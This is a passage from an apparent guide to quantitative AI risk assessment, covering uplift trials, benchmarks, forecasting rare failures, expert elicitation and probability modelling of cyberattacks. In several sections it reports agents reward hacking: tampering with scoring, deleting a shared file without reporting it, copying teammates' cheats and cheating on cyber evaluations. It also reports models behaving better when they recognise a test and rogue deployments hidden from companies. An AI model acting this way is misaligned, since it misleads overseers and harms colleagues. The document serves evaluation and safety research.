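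Some assessors fill the gap by asking experts to translate scores into probabilities of a successful attack. METR took a different approach in its first *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It combined results from six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges with confidential information about how the companies use and monitor their agents. METR then considered what the agents could do, whether they would try to do harm, and whether the safeguards would stop them. It concluded that agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission) but could not hide a large one from a company actively looking for it. This conclusion is much closer to a risk estimate than a score is, but it covers only some of the steps that lead to harm and gives no probability.

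### A randomised trial with laboratory novices

A controlled trial with people comes closest to measuring uplift directly. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group, of 77, could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on laboratory tasks that together stand in for making a virus. The staff who graded the results didn't know who had used AI.

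The main outcome was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by about 2.6.

The interval is so wide because only nine people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and the specialists and forecasters they surveyed expected 12% and 27%. At the 6.6% rate they saw without AI, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. For an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, a trial would need roughly 320 people in each group. This trial took more than 20,000 hours of participants' time, which helps explain why nobody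 runs one for every new model.

Some of the other results suggest a modest benefit. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. In an analysis that pooled all the tasks, estimated success on a typical task was about 1.4 times as high for the AI group, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. But the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis would be.

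An assessor who reads "no significant difference" as "no uplift" could badly underestimate the risk. In the earlier biology example, an attempt succeeded with probability 0.50 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.005 when AI helped with planning but not with laboratory work. Multiplying the laboratory stage by each end of the trial's interval gives a range of 0.0012 to 0.0131. This range depends on the trial resembling a real attempt, but the participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project, all of which would make a real attempt harder.

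The trial also shows that benchmarks can mislead. Leading models were already outperforming experts on biology benchmarks, yet they gave these novices little measurable help. One possible reason is that specialists write benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or how to recognise a wrong answer. Another is that many laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

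Tests on a computer leave out this manual skill. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), 57 biology novices answered benchmark questions or did programming tasks. Unlike a benchmark run without people, such a study can measure how well novices get useful answers from a model, but it cannot measure what they could then do in a laboratory.

The null result is even weaker evidence about newer models. The participants mostly used models from mid-2025, and GPT-5 became available to them only in the last weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case. Novices may also have become better at using AI since the study.

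Other findings from the trial will stay useful for longer. The 6.6% success rate without AI is a measured baseline, which assessors rarely have. The chat logs show mistakes the models made, such as recommending the wrong materials. An assessor can check fairly cheaply whether a current model still makes those mistakes. If it doesn't, the assessor has much less reason to expect another null result and more reason to pay for a new trial.

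### Why a misbehaviour rate does not transfer

Gray Swan also measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, a behavior researchers call reward hacking. An agent might tamper with the program that scores its work, or reach its goal by doing something it shouldn't. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished the task without reporting the deletion.

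Gray Swan tested 20 models in 25 such scenarios and published the results in December 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. An assessor who tested only one of these models and used its rate for the other would be wrong by a factor of nearly 80.

Results from another model by the same developer aren't a much safer guide to how a model will behave. Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of runs, far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1%. The margin of error for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so chance could explain some of the smaller differences between models, but not the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%.

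A good result on one kind of misbehaviour doesn't guarantee a good result on another. Google's newest models cheated more than the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but Faisal reports that Google's were among the strongest at resisting attackers who hide instructions in material an agent reads.

The same model can also behave very differently in another setting. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When agents worked together and could see one another's submissions, 94% of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat then cheated, although agents working alone rarely did. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% of the agents that saw it cheated. As with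 the sepsis teams, tests of single agents would have missed most of this cheating.

METR put little weight on benchmarks of misbehaviour when it assessed the four companies. It relied more on incidents, on cheating in its own difficult tasks and on what the companies' training methods reward. That seems right for judging whether agents might cause a catastrophe, since nobody knows how the rate of cheating in 25 scenarios relates to that risk. The cheating rates are more useful to a company choosing between models for work that resembles the scenarios.

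### Forecasting failures too rare for a test

After a test without failures, the 3/*n* bound gives an upper limit on how often failures happen in real use, but it doesn't distinguish a query that nearly produced a dangerous answer from one that never would. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use that difference in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to forecast failures that haven't happened yet.

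A language model can answer the same query differently each time. Jones and colleagues define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. In an ordinary test, the tester takes one answer and records whether it is dangerous, so a query with a 1 in 1,000 chance and a query with a 1 in a billion chance will almost always look equally safe. To tell them apart, testers can ask the same query many times. They can also calculate the probability of a particular dangerous answer directly from the model, which takes much less computation.

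They then rank the queries and look only at the ten with the highest probabilities. In a test of 1,000 queries, the tenth highest marks roughly the top 1 in 100 and the highest roughly the top 1 in 1,000. Suppose these two probabilities are 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk from 9 to 6, or to two thirds of its size, while the number of queries has grown tenfold. The method assumes that the exponent keeps shrinking by the same proportion:

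| Number of queries | Exponent | Highest probability expected |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 1 in 1 billion |
| 1,000 | 6 | 1 in 1 million |
| 10,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 2.67 | About 1 in 460 |

In this invented example, no query in the test had more than a one in a million chance of producing a dangerous answer. But the developer should expect 100,000 queries to include one that produces a dangerous answer about once in every 460 tries.

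In the researchers' notation, each query with elicitation probability *p* gets a score

*ψ* = −log(−log *p*)

which rises as *p* rises. If *ψ*(*n*) is the score that only 1 query in *n* exceeds, then for large *n*

log(1/*n*) = *aψ*(*n*) + *b*

where *a* and *b* are constants. The equation describes a straight line, which Jones and colleagues fit through the ten highest scores and extend to larger values of *n*. They expect a straight line because of extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For a broad class of distributions, those values follow one of three patterns whatever the rest of the data look like. Jones and colleagues assume the pattern known as the Gumbel distribution, which gives the straight line.

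The forecast can also reveal a danger spread over many queries, which a developer would miss by looking only for a single query that reliably produces a dangerous answer. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 50,000 chance of producing one, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − 0.00002)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%.

To check the method, Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, generated 100,000 queries asking for instructions on each of 19 dangerous substances. They used small samples of the queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability in much larger ones. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with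 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. A forecast that is too low is the more dangerous mistake, because the developer may release a model it would otherwise have held back.

These results depend on several assumptions:

- **The queries stay the same in kind.** The large samples came from the same source as the small ones. Real attackers change their approach when something fails, and ordinary users find new uses.
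- **The line stays straight.** A test may be too small to include the kind of query that is most dangerous, in which case its ten highest scores lie on the wrong line.
- **Ten results are enough.** With so few, one unusual query can noticeably change the forecast.

Jones and colleagues also checked forecasts only up to about a thousand times the size of the test. Going from a thousand queries to a billion means extrapolating by a factor of a million. They think the method would still work at that scale, but checking would be too expensive.

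A developer can check its forecasting method by holding back most of its test results, predicting them from the rest, and comparing the predictions with the actual results. After release, it can keep measuring the highest elicitation probability among real queries. If that probability rises faster than forecast, either users are sending different queries from those in the test or the line used to make the forecast was wrong. The developer then has some warning before the first dangerous answer.

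### How tests mislead, and how to notice

Testers call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer separate the best models. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, scores of 97 and 99 differ by two tasks, which could easily be chance even if one model is far more capable. Saturation is fairly easy to notice because scores bunch together at the top and uncertainty about the best models grows. The result is still useful as a minimum estimate of what a model can do.

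This happened to one of the most widely used measures of AI progress, METR's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In May 2026 the longest time horizon of any model was 12 hours. The blogger foxphilip noted in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that this was close to the most that METR's tasks could measure. Longer tasks are expensive to build and check. When METR (2026) updated its task set in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the time for the rest. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the range for its time horizon was 2.3 times the central estimate. METR has since added longer tasks.

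A high score may also come from cheating, which can make a model appear to have a capability it never used. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports finding cheating in all of its capability evaluations. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, examined the records of 1,518 runs by 22 models on cybersecurity tasks. The models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% of the time without cheating. The cheating included searching the internet for published solutions.

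An assessor who looked only at the scores would not have known that models were cheating. An earlier audit of successful runs on such tasks found cheating in 3.4% of them, while Kouremetis found it in 37.1%. The most reliable check is to read what the model did and report honest passes separately. Telling models not to cheat helps, but eight models still got some of their passes by cheating under the strictest instructions Kouremetis tried.

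If a model recognises a test and behaves better than usual, the measured rate of misbehaviour will be too low. Because the most capable models still write out their reasoning on hard tasks, testers can search that reasoning for remarks about being tested. Finding none doesn't prove that the model failed to recognise the test, since it may not write down everything that affects its behaviour.

Comparing the test with real use is a stronger check. Suppose an agent deletes files without permission in 10 of 1,000 test runs, but in 40 of 1,000 randomly chosen real sessions with similar tasks. Chance alone would almost never produce such a difference. The agent may have recognised the test, or the test may have been unrealistic in some other way. Either way, the assessor shouldn't rely on the 1% rate from the test. Before release there are no real sessions to compare with, but testers can make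 the same scenario more realistic in stages and see whether misbehaviour becomes more common.

Testers can also fail to bring out everything a model can do. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 40% of the people with AI never uploaded an image for the models to analyse, and some barely used the models. Low use doesn't fully explain the result, because the heavier users did no better at one of the core tasks. But people with more than four hours of training might have got more help from the models. In a benchmark, poor instructions, missing tools or too little time may lower a model's score. An assessor can check for this by giving the model better tools and more attempts. If the score rises from 20% to 35% and then to 50%, the testers stopped too early and the model's real ability is probably higher. If it rises only from 48% to 50% and stays there, the testers have more reason to trust it.

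Even a sound result soon goes out of date. METR's original measurements, published in March 2025, showed time horizons doubling about every seven months, or slightly more than threefold growth each year. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth each year. The best public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours. At the newer rate, time horizons measured six months ago would be about a third of today's.

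The figure applies mainly to software tasks whose answers a computer can check. Other abilities may be improving more slowly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. An assessor therefore can't assume that models' ability to help with laboratory work has also grown tenfold in a year, or that it hasn't improved.

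To notice when a result is out of date, assessors can record the model and date of each test and rerun a cheap part of the test on every new model. They should decide in advance how large an improvement would require repeating the expensive part. Without such a rule, a company about to release a model can easily decide that last year's trial is still good enough.

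## Asking experts for probabilities

Tests of an AI system cannot measure some quantities, such as how many criminal groups would adopt it, how often each would attack or how much a victim would pay. Assessors usually get these numbers by asking specialists. If they simply email the question, the specialists will interpret it differently, give ranges that are too narrow and shift their answers towards those of the most senior person.

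Structured elicitation is a family of procedures for reducing these errors. Many descend from the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s. Experts answer in private, see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and answer again. A newer version is the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). It grew out of Australian government requests for help with biosecurity decisions, as Hemming, Burgman and colleagues explain in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*.

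### Writing a question with one meaning

The assessor first needs a panel whose members understand both AI and the harm being assessed. Hemming and colleagues recommend 10 to 20 people, although accuracy improves little beyond 6 to 12. Writing the questions can take longer than recruiting the panel. Hemming and colleagues allow two weeks to four months for preparation, then two to six weeks for the elicitation.

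Experts may interpret the question "How likely is an AI-assisted ransomware attack?" differently. One may be thinking of any attack on anyone, another of a successful attack on a hospital. A usable question specifies the attacker, the victim, the period and what counts as success. An example is "If a criminal group with full access to this model makes 100 attempts in 2027 to break into companies with fewer than 250 employees, how many will end with the group encrypting the company's files?" Asking for a number out of 100 also leaves less room for misunderstanding than asking for a probability. At least two specialists from outside the panel should read the draft question.

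Even in a careful survey, experts can give the same probability while thinking of very different events. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 specialists gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by late 2030 if organisations carried on as usual. "Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or the collapse of democracy worldwide. A single very costly cyberattack might meet the financial threshold without killing anyone.

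The answers are also hard to combine. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. The risks overlap, so the specialists' answers imply a lower figure, but nobody can tell how much lower. The survey's organisers describe the percentages as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies.

Assessors must also decide how narrow to make the questions. The research organisation SaferAI breaks an attack into steps and asks about each one. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) explains that a narrow question gives an expert fewer things to weigh at once. It also describes two drawbacks. A list of steps will miss some routes that an expert would have allowed for when judging the attack as a whole. The experts may also picture a different route at each step, so that their combined answers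 don't describe any attack that could really happen.

Critics would rather describe the AI model to the experts and ask directly how much damage it would do in a year. The experts could then take into account that profitable attacks attract more attackers and that companies improve their defences after heavy losses. SaferAI's researchers reply that experts interpret even narrow questions differently, and that with a broad one nobody could tell whether they disagreed about the risk or were imagining different events. Adding one broad question at the end would show how much the two approaches differ. If the estimates for each step combine to $10 million a year and the same experts directly estimate $500 million, either the steps leave something out or the experts have not thought the total through.

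### From private guesses to a group estimate

For each quantity, the IDEA protocol asks an expert for four numbers in a fixed order:

1. the lowest plausible value;
2. the highest plausible value;
3. the best guess;
4. how confident the expert is, from 50% to 100%, that the truth lies between the first two.

The order matters because people who start with a best guess tend to stay too close to it. Asking for the extremes first makes them think about how the value could be very low or very high. For the probability of a one-off event, the protocol drops the fourth number because few people can say how confident they are in a degree of belief.

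The assessor then converts the ranges to the same confidence level. Suppose an expert's best guess is that 20 of the 100 attempts would succeed, and the expert is 60% confident that the number is between 10 and 40. To get an 80% range, the assessor multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 80/60. The lower end becomes 20 − 10 × 1.33 = 6.7 and the upper end 20 + 20 × 1.33 = 46.7. Experts choose their own confidence level, even though it is later converted, because earlier experiments found less overconfidence with this method than when the assessor asked directly for, say, an 80% range.

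Next, the experts see everyone's estimates under code names and discuss them. The discussion is meant to clear up differences in how they read the question and to let them share evidence, and the facilitator doesn't try to make them agree. Each expert then answers again in private.

Hemming and colleagues give an example in which discussion between rounds improved a group's estimate. They asked experts how many crown-of-thorns starfish a survey would find on part of the Great Barrier Reef. In the first round, all but one expert gave a best guess of 0.5 or less, but the remaining expert's guess raised the group's mean to 10.16. After the discussion, three people changed their answers and the mean fell to 0.32. The true value was 0.14, so the first-round mean was more than 70 times the true value.

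One extreme answer can distort any average. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) examined a large set of expert forecasts with known outcomes and found that the errors appear to be very fat-tailed, meaning enormous mistakes are much more common than a bell curve would suggest. Averages of such numbers may never settle on a stable value, however many people an assessor asks. The median is a safer summary of best guesses, but it would also ignore a lone expert who happened to be right, so the discussion should come before any decision about outliers.

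Averaging the ends of experts' ranges can produce a narrow range that none of the experts believes. Suppose one expert expects 10 to 30 criminal groups to use a model and another expects 170 to 190. The average of the lower ends is 90 and the average of the upper ends is 110, so the combined range falls outside both experts' ranges. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, report that ranges combined in this way failed a standard test of accuracy in 18 of 33 studies. Averaging the probabilities is better. In this example, it gives each expert's range half the weight, which shows the reader that the panel is split. The IDEA guide still recommends averaging the ends because it is quick and experts understand it, but acknowledges the evidence against it.

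### Weighting experts by their accuracy

The simplest way to combine a panel's probabilities is to weight every expert equally. Roger Cooke's "classical model" instead gives more weight to experts who do well on calibration questions. These come from the experts' own field and have answers that the experts don't know but the assessor knows or will soon learn.

The model gives each expert two scores. The first, statistical accuracy, measures whether the truth falls inside the expert's ranges as often as it should. If someone gives ten ranges with 90% confidence, about one should miss. The score is roughly the probability that a well-calibrated expert would miss at least as often by bad luck. It is 26% for two misses in ten, 7% for three, and about 1 in 110,000 for seven. The second score, information, rewards narrow ranges, because an estimate that anywhere from 1 to 99 attempts will succeed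 is rarely wrong but not very useful.

The weight depends on the product of the two scores, and anyone below a minimum accuracy gets no weight. With invented information scores and a minimum accuracy of 0.05, three experts might come out like this:

| Misses in ten | Accuracy | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.26 | 1 | 0.26 | 65% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 2 | 0.14 | 35% |
| 7 | 0.000009 | 4 | 0.00004 | 0 |

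The third expert sounds the most precise and would probably impress people. Experts like this are common. Colson and Cooke (2018) found in *Expert elicitation* that fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate in the 33 studies that used the model between 2006 and March 2015. The best expert's accuracy score was typically hundreds of thousands of times the worst expert's.

It is harder to tell whether the weights improve the final estimate, because people almost never learn the true values of the quantities a panel was set up to estimate. Colson and Cooke therefore held back some calibration questions, computed weights from the rest and tested the weighted panel on the held-back questions. The weighted panels were less accurate than equally weighted ones, even when the weights came from 80% of the questions, but their ranges were about twice as informative. When the two scores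 were multiplied together, the weighted panels scored higher in 26 of the 33 studies.

Cooke invented the method, and earlier tests by other researchers had reached conflicting conclusions. The trade is probably a good one for an engineer who needs a usable range, but it is more doubtful for a catastrophe, where the extreme values that a narrower range leaves out may account for most of the expected harm. An assessor can easily calculate both versions, and Hemming has described how to add Cooke's weights to the IDEA protocol.

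For AI, suitable questions are hard to find. Each study used between 7 and 17, and the experts must not have been able to read the answers beforehand. A developer could ask its panel to predict the results of tests it has run but not published, such as how often a new model gets into a simulated company network. An insurer could ask how many ransomware claims it received last quarter. Experts could also predict the results of trials with people. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, fewer novices succeeded than specialists and forecasters had expected, both with AI and without it. A wrong prediction on one question is little evidence about an expert's accuracy, but a dozen similar questions would begin to show whose ranges to trust.

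All these questions concern fairly ordinary events. Someone who predicts test scores well may have no idea how criminals choose their victims, so each part of a scenario needs its own questions. There can be no such questions about the catastrophe itself, so the assessor has to assume that people who are careful about their uncertainty on ordinary questions are also careful on extreme ones.

### SaferAI's panel of nine

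*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed public example of expert elicitation for AI risk. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They worked on one scenario, in which a moderately skilled criminal group breaks into a small company through software exposed to the internet, steals its data, encrypts its files and demands a ransom.

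The researchers wanted estimates that would remain useful as AI improved, so they asked about levels of ability rather than a particular model. They chose five tasks of increasing difficulty from a set of hacking tests. For each task, they asked what the group could do with an AI model if that was the hardest task the model could reliably solve, meaning more than nine times out of ten. Each expert estimated ten quantities at each of the five levels, which made 50 best guesses per round, with ranges and written reasons. Between the two rounds, the experts met in an online workshop led by experienced forecasters. The exercise covered one of the nine scenarios that SaferAI wanted to model, took eight weeks and cost about $10,000.

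Murray and colleagues could not check the answers against the truth, so they looked at whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's mean, since being far from everyone else is a reason to be less sure. For each expert, they calculated the rank correlation between the width of the ranges and the distance from the mean. A value of 1 would mean that the ranges always widened with distance, and 0 that there was no relationship. The results ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38.

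A low correlation is a reason to question an expert about their ranges, but a poor reason to ignore them. A panelist who knows something the other eight don't will rightly be confident in estimates far from the group's, and will have a low correlation.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the size of the damage, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. This may be partly an effect of the scale, because a probability cannot exceed 1 while the number of attackers has no such limit, but it still affects the result. Two experts' totals differ by a third if one puts a step's chance of success at 60% and the other at 80%, but they differ tenfold if one expects 20 attacking groups and the other 200. Assessors with little time for discussion should therefore spend most of it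 on the quantities.

Some answers look like simple mistakes. One expert's figure for attackers with AI was a third of the figure the researchers had supplied for attackers without it. Another expert gave the same answer for all five levels of ability. Fatigue is a plausible explanation, since each round had 50 questions and Hemming and colleagues advise against asking more than 15 to 20 in a day. They also suggest holding back background data until after the first round, so that people don't anchor on it. SaferAI supplied base rates and past cases from the start. That was probably unavoidable, since the questions were about changes from a baseline, but the shared data made the nine sets of answers less independent than they look.

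Experts don't always accept the numbers they are given, however. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* reports that while preparing the baseline figures, SaferAI asked a reviewer to check 12 probabilities, three of which it had secretly falsified along with the reasons given for them. The reviewer objected to all three. The test involved only one person, but any assessor could easily repeat it.

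A different panel might have given quite different answers. In an earlier SaferAI study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), experts estimated one step, the chance that a cybercrime group successfully develops and deploys malware. Two panels answered the same questions, and one gave consistently lower estimates, by an average of 16.6 percentage points. The experts started from a baseline of 25% without AI, and the difference between the panels was about as large as many of the effects they were trying to estimate.

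### AI models as panellists

The estimates for each scenario cost $10,000 and took eight weeks, so few organisations could keep them up to date. SaferAI therefore also tried a panel of simulated experts. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different cybersecurity specialists and put the same questions to each.

The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities were often lower than the humans', by up to 70%. Because these differences multiplied, the human estimate of total risk could be more than ten times as high as the simulated one. The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did. They sometimes estimated less risk from a more capable AI, which makes no sense because that AI could do everything the weaker one could.

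Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, reran the same study with two other models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, and traced one of the gaps to an ambiguity in the question. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay and that those who pay hand over $550,000. When asked for the size of the ransom, four of the five simulated experts on each panel started by multiplying these figures to get $165,000, the average over all victims. The human experts had estimated the amount from a victim who pays. After Lorenz and Fritz clarified that the question meant this amount, GPT-5.1's estimates stayed within 6% of the human median at every level of AI ability, while those of Opus 4.1 rose to 1.7 times the human figure at the highest level. The apparent disagreement about risk came largely from different readings of the question, which the researchers could discover because they could read the models'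 written reasoning and a second run cost very little.

AI panels make good point estimates on questions with known answers. Lorenz and Fritz asked them to predict how often various AI agents would succeed on three hacking benchmarks. GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 were off by about 4 to 6 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 for someone who guessed the average of the other agents. The ranges they gave were much less reliable, containing the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

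A panel of five simulated experts does not provide five independent opinions if one model plays them all. When the same model played different specialists, its estimates differed by 2.4 points in the first round and by 0.5 after the simulated discussion. When different models played the same specialist, their estimates differed by 4.8 points in the first round and by 4.4 after discussion. Close agreement among specialists played by one model is therefore almost meaningless. An assessor who uses AI panellists should include models from several developers and report how much their first-round estimates differed.

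Asking an AI model how dangerous AI models are is also somewhat circular. Jackson and colleagues point out that the estimator has the same kind of architecture as the system under assessment, and may have the same blind spots. If models generally underestimate how much they help attackers, every simulated panel will repeat that error, and comparing panels won't reveal it. A more capable model might also recognise that it is taking part in a risk assessment and slant its answers, which would make the estimate least reliable for the systems that assessors most need to worry about.

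Using an older model from another developer reduces the second problem but not the first. Having people answer a random sample of the same questions is a better protection. If people and models agree on a sample of 20 questions out of 500, the assessor has some reason to accept the models' answers to the other 480. On present evidence, this would often work for probabilities, but people should still estimate quantities. Officials may want human estimates anyway, because a panel of named specialists has an authority that a model lacks.

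### Superforecasters and AI specialists

Some people are unusually good at turning evidence into probabilities, even on subjects they have never studied. In a forecasting competition that a US intelligence agency funded from 2011, Philip Tetlock's team picked a small group of "superforecasters" from thousands of ordinary volunteers, based only on their results. Superforecasters and specialists disagree about AI risk, so it matters a lot which group gives better estimates.

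The Forecasting Research Institute brought AI specialists and superforecasters together in 2022 for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gives the tournament's estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction this century as roughly 3%, but that was the AI specialists' median. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity, the medians were 12% and 2.1%. The gap hardly closed even though participants spent months exchanging arguments and were rewarded for persuasive ones, so the disagreement was not a simple misunderstanding.

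In 2025, the institute scored the tournament's short-term questions that had been resolved. It found the two groups about equally accurate overall, but both had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. For example, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by 2025, and the specialists 8.6%.

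That outcome was nearly four times as probable (8.6/2.3) on the specialists' view as on the superforecasters'. This is a reason to trust the specialists somewhat more about the speed of progress. It is a much weaker reason to trust them about extinction, because someone can expect very rapid progress and still think that people will keep AI under control. Tetlock's superforecasters also earned their reputation on questions about world events that had plenty of precedents and were resolved quickly. Jackson and colleagues consider it an open question whether such forecasters can usefully estimate how much a particular AI ability would help with a particular step of a cyberattack.

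SaferAI used both groups sensibly by having specialists make the estimates and superforecasters question their reasoning. If an assessor collects estimates from both groups, it is better to report them separately. The average of 0.38% and 3% is 1.7%, which represents neither group and hides the eightfold difference between them.

### Errors that the whole panel shares

A good procedure can remove much of the error caused by vague questions, overconfidence and deference to senior colleagues. It can also average out mistakes that differ from person to person, but it can't correct a mistake that everyone makes.

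Suppose a whole field misjudges some quantity by a typical factor of 10 because nobody has the relevant evidence, and each expert is typically off by a further factor of 10 in either direction. On a base-10 logarithmic scale each error has a size of 1, and independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. One expert's total error is then √(1 + 1) ≈ 1.41 powers of ten, or a factor of about 26. Taking the geometric mean of nine experts' estimates cuts the individual error to a third, so the total error is √(1 + 1/9) ≈ 1.05 powers of ten, or a factor of about 11. Even with a thousand experts the error would still be a factor of about 10, because averaging doesn't reduce the error they share.

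A panel of 272 specialists put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities by late 2030 at 21.5% on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. The interval describes how much the average might change with a different sample of similar people, not how accurate the average is. Four times as many respondents would narrow it to roughly 19% to 24%, even if they knew no more about AI than the original panel.

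Assessors can look for shared errors in the experts' written reasons. If eight of nine experts cite the same benchmark, the assessor should ask for a second set of estimates that assume the benchmark is misleading. If the panel's estimate falls from 30% to 5% under that assumption, the assessor should report both figures, and more testing would probably be more useful than adding a tenth expert.

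## Combining the estimates into an overall risk

Once the team has an estimate for each part of a scenario, it has to combine them. For the misuse of an AI model, SaferAI multiplies four factors:

expected yearly harm = actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × damage per success

Actors are the people or groups who try the attack in a given year. SaferAI counts them separately from the attempts each one makes because AI could raise either number. A chatbot that explains hacking may lead more beginners to try attacks, while an agent that works overnight may let an experienced group attack more companies.

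Suppose 100 criminal groups each attack two companies a year. An attack has five steps, and each step has a 50% chance of success. The chance that the whole attack succeeds is 0.5⁵ = 0.03125, or 1 in 32. The 200 attempts then produce 6.25 successful attacks on average. If each successful attack causes $1 million of damage, the expected harm is $6.25 million a year.

If AI raises the chance of success at every step from 0.5 to 0.6, the whole attack succeeds with probability 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.078, and the expected harm is about $15.6 million. Increasing the probability of each step by a fifth therefore multiplies the expected harm by 2.5. Errors also multiply across steps. If experts overestimate all five steps by 20%, their estimate of the expected harm is 2.5 times too high, and with 14 steps it would be 13 times too high. If the errors are unrelated, they partly cancel, and the estimate would typically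 be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 with five steps and 2 with 14.

### Choosing what to multiply

Multiplying the steps' probabilities is correct only if the attack needs every step. If the team adds a sixth step, "the attackers hide their tracks", with a 50% chance of success, the estimated harm halves, even though many attackers who leave tracks still get their money. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* therefore leaves out steps that merely help an attacker, as well as steps whose failures are already counted in another step. It also advises against splitting a step when there are data on how often the whole step succeeds but not on its parts. For example, if insurers know how often attackers get into small companies but not by which route, experts should estimate "gets in" as a single step.

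Some steps can be completed in more than one way. An attacker might get in by deceiving an employee or by exploiting a software flaw, and can try both. If each method has a 50% chance of working, independently of the other, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%. Sometimes the attacker must choose one method. For example, stolen data can leave a company in disguised network traffic or on an insider's USB stick, but using both may make discovery too likely. If each of these methods has a 50% chance of working, the chance of success is 50%. Multiplying the two probabilities, as if the attacker needed both methods to work, would incorrectly give 25%.

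### When the estimates are wrong together

In the first example, the experts knew that each step had a 50% chance. Suppose instead that they don't know how good the AI model is at hacking. If it is weak, each step has a 20% chance, and if it is strong, each has an 80% chance. They think the two cases are equally likely, so the average chance for each step is still 50%.

The whole attack succeeds with probability 0.2⁵ = 0.00032 if the AI model is weak and 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.328 if it is strong. The average is 0.164, about five times the earlier 0.031, so the expected harm rises from $6.25 million to $32.8 million a year.

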